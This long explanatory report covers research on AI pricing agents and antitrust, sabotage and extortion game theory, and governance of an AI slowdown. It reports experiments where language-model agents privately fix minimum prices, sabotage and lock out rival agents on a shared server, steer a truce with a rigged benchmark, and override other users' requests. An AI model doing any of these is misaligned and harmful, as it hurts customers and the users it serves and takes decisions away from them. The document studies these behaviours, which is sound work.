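These results are more compatible with Keppo and colleagues' than the titles suggest. A difference between sellers undermines high prices when it makes one seller keep cutting its price, as a myopic agent does, or an agent whose rival can't see its prices. A seller that never settles can also undermine high prices, though prices may then drift up instead of down. A difference supports high prices when one seller holds a high price and the others stay just below it, as with Keppo and colleagues' large and small models or Lee's Gemini and DeepSeek. Keppo and colleagues suggest that policymakers encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithm, because their language models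 never settled on a high price with Q-learning programs. Buying language models from different companies may not help, and could raise prices if one model holds a high price and the others follow.

### Setup and communication

Whether a given model competes on price can depend on how its owner connects it to the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical products, where the competitive price is close to cost. Agents that set a price every period, after reading the full history of both sellers' prices, kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of how their own prices had performed, and updated their pricing every 25 periods, moved towards the competitive price when they faced one another. The second setup also costs less to run because it calls the model far less often, so some firms may choose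 it without considering competition law.

Bichler and colleagues also found a reason for firms to adopt language models. Conventional learning programs experiment a lot before they settle, which took up to ten million periods in these markets. The language models profited from the programs' mistakes during that time.

Pricing agents that can talk to each other can agree on a high price instead of finding it by trial and error. Anthropic had three to eight agents play a Bertrand pricing game in which each had the same wholesale cost and the goal of maximising its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Agents that couldn't communicate directly still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board, and Anthropic counts this as collusion too.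 Matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because competition can also lead sellers to charge the same price by driving prices down to cost. They indicate collusion only if they are well above the wholesale cost.

Fish and colleagues point to a similar result from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, a test in which AI models run simulated vending-machine businesses. In a 2026 experiment, the agents could communicate other than through their prices, and they used this communication to collude.

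### What happens in real markets?

Companies have begun to use language models for pricing. Delta Air Lines, for instance, has announced that generative AI helps set some of its domestic fares, as Keppo and colleagues note. But these uses are too recent to have produced much public data, so nearly all the field evidence concerns older pricing software.

The best-known study, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), examined German petrol stations. According to Lee's summary, in local markets with two stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. A more recent study, by Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), covers many industries. Fish and colleagues report that it found firms that adopted AI pricing then had faster growth in their markups (the gap between price and cost).

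Growing markups after firms adopt pricing software are weak evidence of collusion. Good software may find customers who are willing to pay more, which would raise even a monopolist's profits. Firms that expect strong demand may also be the most willing to pay for new software.

The German study is more informative because it compares cases where one station adopted the software with cases where two did. If the software only helped a station understand its own customers, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. Several explanations still fit the result. The two programs may have learned to punish price cuts. They may also both have underestimated how sensitive customers are to price, as in Wu and Zeevi's simulation, which also requires two programs. If both stations bought from the same supplier, its software may have given them similar advice, as in Cao and Hu's model.

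Lee cites a 2023 study by Brown and MacKay, which found that prices can rise for every seller even when only some have fast software. A slow seller that knows its rival will instantly match any price cut has little to gain from cutting, so it charges more, and so does the rival. This happens without any agreement, and the fast seller may never have to punish a price cut.

Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using data on who adopted what, and when. In a simulation, they can test for punishment by forcing a price cut, but an investigator of a real market would need a court order or a cooperative firm to do the same.

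### Why collusion without an agreement is usually legal

American antitrust law allows firms to charge high prices but bans agreements between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids any contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Two petrol stations on opposite corners may watch each other's signs and match every increase, as long as each decides independently. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that a plaintiff cannot bring such a case on parallel conduct alone and must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. This rule reflects the difficulty, which Stephen Breyer raised, of ordering a firm to ignore its rivals' likely reactions.

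Most of the conduct in these experiments would probably be legal under that rule. In the markets studied by Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues, and Lee, the agents see only each other's prices, and their owners ask only for profit. Even a cautious owner might not suspect a problem. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no.

Anthropic's agents with a private channel raise a different legal question. Managers who privately agreed on minimum prices would be committing a crime in the United States. If two programs make such an agreement, a court would have to decide whether it counts as an agreement between their owners when the owners knew nothing about it.

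Lee raises a further problem for rules that assign blame based on each seller's conduct. The seller whose model raises the price gains little, while the sellers that gain the most are followers that may never have raised a price. A fine based on who led the increase would fall mainly on the firm that gained the least and leave the followers' profits untouched.

### The RealPage case

The most prominent American case on pricing software did not raise these questions, because it concerned shared confidential data. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords every day. The Department of Justice sued it, arguing that the software used competing landlords' private information to help them raise rents together. The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025).

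ProPublica reported that RealPage agreed, in settling a Justice Department antitrust suit, to stop offering software that uses landlords' non-public, competitively sensitive data to recommend rents, and to end the market surveys that gathered such data. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

Some of the landlords in the case have settled separately. In March 2026 the same court approved the Department's settlement with Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units. Greystar had also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reported. LivCor, another landlord, also settled with nine states for $7 million, and a judge approved the deal in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

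RealPage settled, so the court never ruled on whether its rent recommendations amounted to price fixing. The settlement also does not restrict programs that use only public prices, as the agents in the experiments do.

The settlement takes confidential data away from every landlord that uses the software. Keppo and colleagues argue that their experiment supports the Department's approach, because prices fell when one seller lost access to its rival's price history. But the other seller kept its access and could exploit the uninformed one, and the experiment did not test two equally uninformed sellers. In the GPT-5-mini version, prices stayed 42% above the competitive level even when only one seller had its rival's price history.

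### New laws in California and New York

State legislatures have written rules specifically for pricing software. California's AB 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", which it defines as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The law forbids using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits under the state's antitrust law easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

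If two shops separately ask the same language model for pricing advice, and each gives it the other's public prices, they might well be using a "common pricing algorithm" under AB 325. But the law doesn't forbid them to follow the advice if there is no conspiracy or coercion.

New York went further, but only for housing. Under a law signed in October 2025, landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents with software that collects data from several landlords and recommends prices count as having agreed not to compete, without separate proof of an agreement. The law applies whether the data are public or confidential. RealPage challenged it in federal court the following month, arguing that it violates freedom of speech. The law is aimed at shared software, and would not obviously cover two landlords whose separate agents learn to match each other's rents.

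### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU law forbids "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so it covers firms that knowingly cooperate without making a deal. In *Eturas* (2016), a travel booking system had sent agencies a message saying it would cap their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies which knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm, much as it is for an employee. An owner whose agent fixed prices over a private channel would therefore struggle to blame the software. But the law still lets a firm adapt intelligently to what its rivals do, and an agent that reacts only to public prices seems to do no more than that.

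The UK has similar rules on agreements. In 2016 its Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod, an online poster seller, for agreeing with a rival that neither would undercut the other on Amazon. The firms used repricing software to carry out the deal, but the offence was the agreement between people.

The authority can also investigate a whole market and order changes if competition isn't working, even when it finds no agreement and no firm has broken the law. In 2014 its predecessor used this power against tacit coordination among British cement producers and ordered one of them to sell a plant. The power could in principle also reach pricing agents that keep prices high merely by watching one another. However, the cement inquiry took two years, and an owner can change an agent's pricing by adding one line to its prompt.

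## When does an agent gain by damaging or threatening a rival?

Sellers that keep prices high gain by leaving one another alone, but an agent can also gain by deliberately harming a rival. In a contest that rewards whoever finishes ahead, for instance, a rival's failure helps the agent as much as its own success. A threat can be enough if the rival gives in.

### Sabotage in a contest

Suppose two agents make the same product, and the one with more output at the end gets a larger payment. Luck also matters, so an agent level with its rival has a 50% chance of winning, and each unit of lead adds 5 percentage points. An agent can gain a unit of lead by making one more unit or by destroying one of its rival's. Making *e* units costs *e*²/2, and destroying *d* units costs *d*².

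If the winner's payment exceeds the loser's by 40, a unit of lead is worth 5% of 40, or 2. Each agent increases its production until a little more would cost 2 per unit, which happens at *e* = 2. It likewise increases its sabotage up to *d* = 1. Both agents do this, so they stay level, each with 1 unit left after the other's sabotage and a 50% chance of winning. Neither gains from the sabotage, but an agent that stopped while its rival continued would fall behind.

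Only the gap between the two payments affects these choices, because an agent gets at least the loser's payment either way. In the table, each unit is worth 6 to the business owner, and "net value" is the value of one agent's remaining output minus the cost of that agent's production and sabotage.

| Gap between payments | Units made | Units destroyed | Net value | Net value if sabotage were impossible |
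|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 80 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| 120 | 6 | 3 | −9 | 18 |

The best gap is 120 if the agents can't hurt each other, but only 40 if they can. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, reached the same conclusion about employees. When pay depends on comparisons with colleagues, narrowing pay differences reduces uncooperative behaviour, and some narrowing is efficient.

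Paying each agent for its own output would remove the incentive, because an agent would then earn nothing by destroying a rival's work. Having more contestants also weakens the incentive. In a contest of ten, an agent that sabotages one rival still has eight others to beat, and all eight benefit from the sabotage without contributing to it. A market with two leading firms is closer to the example. The labs racing in Gan's model compete for a prize of this kind, but they can only speed themselves up, not slow each other down.

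### Extortion without a word

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can make demands through its pattern of play alone. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player, X, can impose a linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player, Y, does:

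α*s*X + β*s*Y + γ = 0.

They call the strategies that do this *zero-determinant strategies*, because the proof works by making a determinant equal to zero. X can't impose every such relation, since its chances of cooperating have to stay between 0 and 1. It can, however, impose this one:

*s*X − 1 = χ(*s*Y − 1).

The 1 is the score each player gets from mutual defection, and χ is the *extortion factor*. If χ = 3, X's gain over that score is three times Y's.

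X needs to remember only the last round. The table shows Press and Dyson's example for χ = 3. An added column shows why the strategy works by giving X's payoff above 1 in the last round minus three times Y's payoff above 1.

| Last round | X's surplus − 3 × Y's surplus | X's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 22/26 |
| Only X cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13/26 |
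| Only Y cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

Suppose cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, X's expected cooperation falls by 4/26, from 1 to 22/26. In every row, the change is 1/26 of the number in the middle column. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because X's cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The middle column must therefore average zero too, which is the relation X wanted to impose.

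If Y always cooperates, X defects in 4 rounds out of 11 on average, and X gets about 3.73 per round while Y gets about 1.91. If Y always defects, both end up with 1. Y can't get more than 1.91 with any strategy, even one that uses a longer memory. If Y only adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score, as a simple learning program does, it will therefore tend towards full cooperation, which also raises X's score.

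Y can resist only by refusing to cooperate. X loses three points for every point Y gives up by defecting, so Y may hold out in the hope that X will settle for less. Press and Dyson compare this to the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing is pointless if X will never change its strategy. But X can't demand too much, because as χ grows, X's best possible score approaches only 4.33 while Y's approaches 1, at which point Y has no reason to cooperate.

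Sellers who punish undercutting with price cuts also rely on a threat, but that threat can hold both sellers to the same terms, whereas an extortionist uses a threat to get a larger share.

### Why extortion often fails

Two extortioners who play each other get stuck in mutual defection, because neither ever cooperates after it, and they score 1 each per round. An extortioner does no better against *tit-for-tat*, which copies the other player's last move. Press and Dyson point out that tit-for-tat is a zero-determinant strategy with χ = 1, so it forces the two scores to be equal. Equal scores satisfy the extortioner's relation only if both are 1. Compared with always cooperating, playing tit-for-tat lowers the player's own score by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73.

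A strategy can beat its rival in every match and still die out. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), Adami and Hintze studied a related strategy that holds its opponent's score at 2. It gets about 2.45 against Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move if the result was good and switches if it was bad. But Pavlov players get 3 from one another, while the coercive players get only 2. In a population where successful strategies spread, Pavlov took over whatever the starting mix. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that forgiving strategies dominate in all but the smallest populations.

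These results depend on extortioners having to deal with one another. Adami and Hintze show that a coercive strategy can be stable if its users recognise and cooperate with each other, although they expect opponents to learn to defeat this recognition. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) notes that extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations. Extortion might therefore work better for AI agents that deal mainly with people, and for copies of one model that can identify each other.

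People often refuse to be extorted even when cooperating would earn them more. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without being told what they were playing against. Some programs were extortionate. Others were generous, meaning they rewarded cooperation but never earned more than the student. The students cooperated 34.2% of the time with extortioners and 67.7% with generous programs. The extortioners earned more than their opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

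People may be less willing to give up earnings for such a punishment when they know they're facing a machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people knew they were playing against programs and played for longer, and ended up cooperating about as much with extortioners as with generous programs. More than half of the extortioners earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. The extra time to learn may explain part of the difference.

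Human extortioners also do better when their victims are in a weak position. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than others because they could replace their partners. Thirteen of the 29 powerful players turned to extortion. They earned 27.1 cents on average and their partners earned 16.1, while the other powerful players earned 22.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people do try to extort one another, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts only ended the cooperation.

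*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that victims could not stop extortion by resisting when the extortioner stood to win a prize for finishing ahead. This combines the two mechanisms, because an extortioner in a contest loses less from a victim's refusal when the refusal also hurts the victim.

The *Game Theory* chapter of an online AI safety textbook suggests that AI agents might use extortion. It cites extortion's success in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, along with traits such as long-range planning and stable goals. Extortion succeeds less generally than this implies, but stable goals would help, because an extortioner has to outlast its victim's refusal. An agent will find it harder to convince a victim that holding out is useless if its owner can rewrite its instructions at any time. The extortioners in the prisoner's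 dilemma experiments were people or fixed formulas, so the results don't establish whether a language model would adopt such a strategy by itself.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Language-model agents have attacked one another in an experiment, though not for a prize. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test in which three copies of a Claude model worked on a shared server. Each was told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each of several models, and each run lasted four hours.

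All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage their work. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- force, where one agent shut the others out of the system
- withdrawal, where all but one gave up
- truce, where all three agreed on a way to end the conflict
- no settlement within the four hours

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by hyrax.dev, a company that sells code-checking software, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 60% of Opus 4.6's ended by force. The other three endings together made up about 40% of each model's runs.

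In some Mythos 5 runs, an agent first shut the others out, then reversed this and made a truce. Anthropic counted those runs as truces, so the 98% doesn't mean that the model was peaceful. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily more cooperative and may use force sooner.

Some of the truces also left people outside the agreement worse off. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest. The agent using Rust helped choose a test that looked neutral but that it expected to win. The other two then conceded and abandoned what their users had asked for. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that the right to decide had passed from the users to the agents. At most one of the three users could have got what they wanted even without the agreement, but the agents didn't consult the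 users before settling which of them would lose out.

This experiment tests how agents handle a conflict, but it can't show whether they harm one another because they expect to gain from it. The researchers gave the agents tasks that could not all succeed and enough control over the server to shut one another out. They offered no reward for damage and did not vary what an agent stood to gain. Some of the sabotage may have been a response to hostility that the agents wrongly perceived. To test Lazear's theory, researchers could vary a prize for finishing first and measure whether sabotage increases with it. The percentages also don't measure how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

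Agents can interfere with one another even on everyday tasks. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Agents sometimes overrode other users' requests, though how often varied considerably between models and settings.

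### Losing a negotiation

An agent can also gain at someone else's expense by bargaining better, without damaging or threatening anyone. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold used goods for 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents negotiated and closed deals without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People exchanged goods only for one all-Opus run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

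For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. They might have looked more closely if the mixed runs had involved real money.

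A bargaining loss of this kind is not an externality, because the seller who gets the lower price is a party to the deal and could have refused it. Suppose the bike is worth $30 to its seller and $80 to its buyer. Selling it creates $50 of value whether the price is $65 or $38. The price only determines how the $50 is split, and both sides are better off than without a deal. The group would lose if a weak agent missed deals that would have benefited both sides. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, but some of those may have been deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

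A threat differs from hard bargaining when it leaves the victim worse off than if the two had never met. By that standard, Press and Dyson's extortioner may only be a hard bargainer, since its victim gets 1.91 and mutual defection would give each player 1. Whether this is extortion depends on what defection means in practice. If it means refusing to trade, each player would have had 1 anyway, but if it means disrupting the other's service, the victim is cooperating to avoid harm that the extortioner would otherwise cause.

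The argument that the losing side agreed to the deal is also weaker when an agent agreed on its behalf. The employees in Project Deal accepted in advance whatever their agents settled on and never approved individual prices. People who negotiate for themselves can learn from a bad bargain, but an owner who never notices that their agent made one has no reason to change agents.

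## When does a bad equilibrium justify outside oversight?

An overseer is a party outside the game, such as a regulator, auditor, court or platform, that can observe the players and change their payoffs. When all the players end up worse off than they need to be, it is tempting to conclude that they need one. That conclusion requires four premises:

1. The equilibrium is worse than some attainable alternative, counting everyone's gains and losses, including outsiders'.
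2. The players can't reach that alternative by themselves.
3. An overseer can bring it about, or at least make it more likely.
4. The overseer's costs and mistakes are smaller than the gain.

Suppose the alternative to a bad equilibrium is worth 100 more to everyone combined. If the players have a 30% chance of reaching it alone and a 60% chance with an overseer, the overseer adds 30 on average, not 100. If the overseer costs 20 to run and its mistakes do 15 of damage, it makes things worse by 5 on average.

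### The slowdown dispute of 2026

The debate over slowing AI development tests all four premises. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. SmarterX counted more than 1,300 signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, which is a smaller request than a slowdown.

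In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

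In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day.

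In September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow down. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The companies therefore face accusations whether they coordinate privately or ask the government to do it for them.

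### Is a better outcome attainable?

Whether an equilibrium is bad can depend on whether we count everyone it affects. The ten sellers who keep cutting prices would all rather stop, but they lose 70 in total while their customers gain 100, so no outsider should intervene to stop the cuts.

Slowing the AI race also harms outsiders. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a delay in useful AI would have similar victims. The delay is worthwhile only if it prevents greater harm, which depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. In Gan's model, too, slowing down helps only if safety research continues during the delay.

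People disagree about how much harm there is to prevent. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that hacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sacks told CBS News that such fears are "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Both claims are judgments rather than measurements, and both men have financial interests in the outcome.

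A formal model can't establish that an equilibrium is bad if it assumes the harm. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, shows that people may rely on AI more than is good for society. In this model, workers lose pay if their output falls below the average. When one worker uses more AI, the average rises and the others have to use more too. Heavy use also erodes people's ability to catch AI's errors, which makes a crisis more likely for everyone. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but whether real workers lose their skills as fast as the model assumes is an empirical question.

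### Bargaining the harm away

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people involved in an externality can sometimes remove it by making a deal. Suppose an AI company downloads a website at full speed, which is worth $30 to the company and costs the site $50 in crashes. If the site has the right to refuse, the company will offer at most $30 for permission, which is less than the site would lose, so the company slows down. If the company has the right to download at full speed, the site can pay it $40 to slow down, and both gain $10. The company slows down in either case, and the legal right determines only whether the site has to pay for it.

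Suppose the site could prevent the crashes by renting a bigger server for 10. If the site has the right to refuse downloads, the company pays for the server and keeps downloading. If the company has the right to download, the site pays. Either way they find the cheapest solution, whereas a regulator who banned fast downloads would destroy 30 of value to avoid a problem that costs 10 to fix.

Coase knew that real bargaining is costly, and there are three common reasons why it fails:

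- **Many victims.** If 5,000 users of the site lose 0.01 each, no user will spend an hour negotiating, and each would rather let the others pay.
- **No way to commit.** The company could take the 40 and speed up again next month. Other companies might also start downloading in order to get paid to stop, which turns the deal into extortion.
- **Hidden conduct.** If the company disguises its requests as ordinary visitors, the site can't tell whether it is getting the restraint it paid for.

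All three apply to the AI race. There are billions of outsiders, companies develop models in private, and a promise not to build something is hard to enforce. The developers are few enough to negotiate with each other, but a deal among them leaves out everyone else. Coase's argument works when everyone affected takes part in the bargain. A cartel's bargain does harm because its customers have no part in it.

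### Governing a commons without a government

Users of a shared resource often do better than Hardin's herdsmen or Coase's strangers. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many such cases in 1990. In Alanya, Turkey, about a hundred fishers used to fight over the best places to set their nets. Their cooperative worked out a system in which they draw lots each September for named sites. Each day until January, every boat moves one site east, and after that they move west, so everyone gets a turn at the good sites. A fisher whose turn it is will be there at dawn and will notice a cheat, so monitoring takes almost no extra effort.

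The Swiss village of Törbel has had a rule since 1517 that nobody may send more cows to the common pasture than they can feed over the winter. The official who fined offenders could keep half of each fine, which made it worthwhile to punish them.

Ostrom found that lasting systems tend to have clear boundaries, rules that users help to write, monitoring, and penalties that start small. She also described fisheries, including two others in Turkey, where users failed to organise. Her cases show that self-government is possible and what helps it succeed, but not how often it succeeds, because she did not choose them at random.

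Frontier AI developers have one of these advantages, since they are few and deal with one another repeatedly. But Ostrom's fishers were protecting their own catch, while most of the people an AI disaster would hurt are not developers. Ostrom also found that users need outside authorities to let them organise. American antitrust law may forbid AI companies from doing so, in which case an overseer could start by allowing them to cooperate.

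Amodei describes another way companies might improve without an overseer, a "race to the top". Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei reports that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a race to build more powerful AI, and that recruits may praise a practice just to fit in. Amodei concedes that the pull in the other direction is very real, and now wants a law as well.

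### Different games need different remedies

| Game | What the players want | What an overseer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad equilibria coexist | The good equilibrium, if they can trust one another | Show each player what the others are doing |
| Only the bad equilibrium exists | A better outcome that none of them would stick to | Change the payoffs |
| The players prefer an outcome that harms outsiders | To keep things as they are | Act for outsiders, against the players' joint interest |

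Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the labs in the second row. If they move only once, that could be right, and neither a promise nor more information would help. An overseer would have to make speed less profitable, for example through taxes or liability.

In the middle case of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the firms are in the first row, and the overseer's job is much easier. In their example, a firm with a small lead gains about 0.025 by slowing down if its rival then slows down too, and loses about 0.005 if the rival keeps racing. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks its rival is at least 17% likely to reciprocate. An evaluator who can confirm what each firm is doing might provide that much assurance without fining anyone. Funding more safety research is not a full substitute, because Fudenberg and Koh show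 that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

Low-hazard racing belongs in the third row, and so does collusion. At a hazard of 0.4, two racing firms in the same example gain about 0.033 between them compared with pacing, and no amount of trust would persuade them to slow down. But the losses to outsiders don't have to be large to outweigh that gain. If those losses are discounted at the firms' own rate, a disaster has to cost outsiders only about 0.28, in units in which each firm starts out earning 1 per unit of time. (This leaves out what customers gain from faster progress, which could tip the balance back.)

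A remedy that works in one of these games can do harm in another. Seeing one another's progress may help developers pace themselves, but seeing one another's prices may help sellers collude. An overseer has to know which game the players are in before promoting transparency.

### One kind of agreement, two effects

We can't tell from companies' request for a common rule whether the rule would help or harm everyone else, because sellers would also welcome a rule against cutting prices. Suppose two AI companies agree to delay their next models by six months. The table shows who gains and who loses from the delay if the models are harmless and if they are dangerous.

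| | Harmless models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Companies gain from weaker competition | +20 | +20 |
| Customers lose from waiting | −30 | −30 |
| The public gains from a lower risk of disaster | 0 | +50 |
| Total | −10 | +40 |

The contract and its effects on the companies and their customers would be the same in both cases. Since the companies gain 20 either way, their support for the delay doesn't show that the models are dangerous. Someone has to assess the third row separately. With these numbers, the delay is worthwhile on average if the models are at least 20% likely to be dangerous.

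Under American law, mostly the first two rows matter. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement among competitors to limit output is normally illegal whatever its purpose, and that a coordinated pause takes that form. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, which the Court called "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the danger is catastrophic and would mostly hurt people who aren't their customers. But a company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage, so its lawyers may advise against the risk.

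A pause also becomes legally riskier as it becomes more effective. If each company decides for itself when to stop, there is little legal danger, but each has reason to doubt that the others will stop. Commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties would keep companies to the pause, but they would prove that there was an agreement. Felstead considers a compromise in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses. This is easier to defend legally, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

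The subscribers' lawsuit relies on this body of law. It concerns September 12, when Amodei published the first essay and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They object to "collective restraint" but not to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

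One question is whether the companies agreed to anything. Publicly praising a proposal is not the same as committing to carry it out, and Amodei wrote in his essay that some forms of coordination would need government support. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for safety conversations, while Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. Another question is whether such an agreement would harm the public. The plaintiffs' own lawyer weakens that part of the case by saying that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements control its safety. In Gan's model, individual restraint achieves much less than a common rule, so someone who believes the lawyer's warning should want more than individual restraint.

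The plaintiffs have a stronger argument about who should decide. They accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A law requiring a pause would remove most of the legal problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Without such a law, Congress or the antitrust agencies could still protect some kinds of cooperation. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points to an existing law that treats joint research more leniently but excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could add a temporary exception for restrictions tied to a specific danger. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that usually opposes regulation, has also asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety.

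Others see the request for an exemption as an excuse to collude. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". The terms of an exemption could guard against this by letting companies share the results of safety tests but not prices or launch plans. A pause could also end automatically once a model passed its tests, which would make it much less useful to a cartel.

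### Would the companies write the rules?

If companies can't safely coordinate among themselves, they have to go to the government, and Sacks objects to that step. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A few companies gain a lot from a favourable rule and lobby hard for it, while each customer loses too little to fight back, so the political system has the same problem of many victims that it was supposed to solve.

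A rule can favour large companies even if it applies equally to everyone. A $10 million audit takes 0.1% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $10 billion, but 20% if it is $50 million. David Sacks made this kind of argument about a proposed rule for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Leading models use about 100 times that many, so the rule would also cover smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

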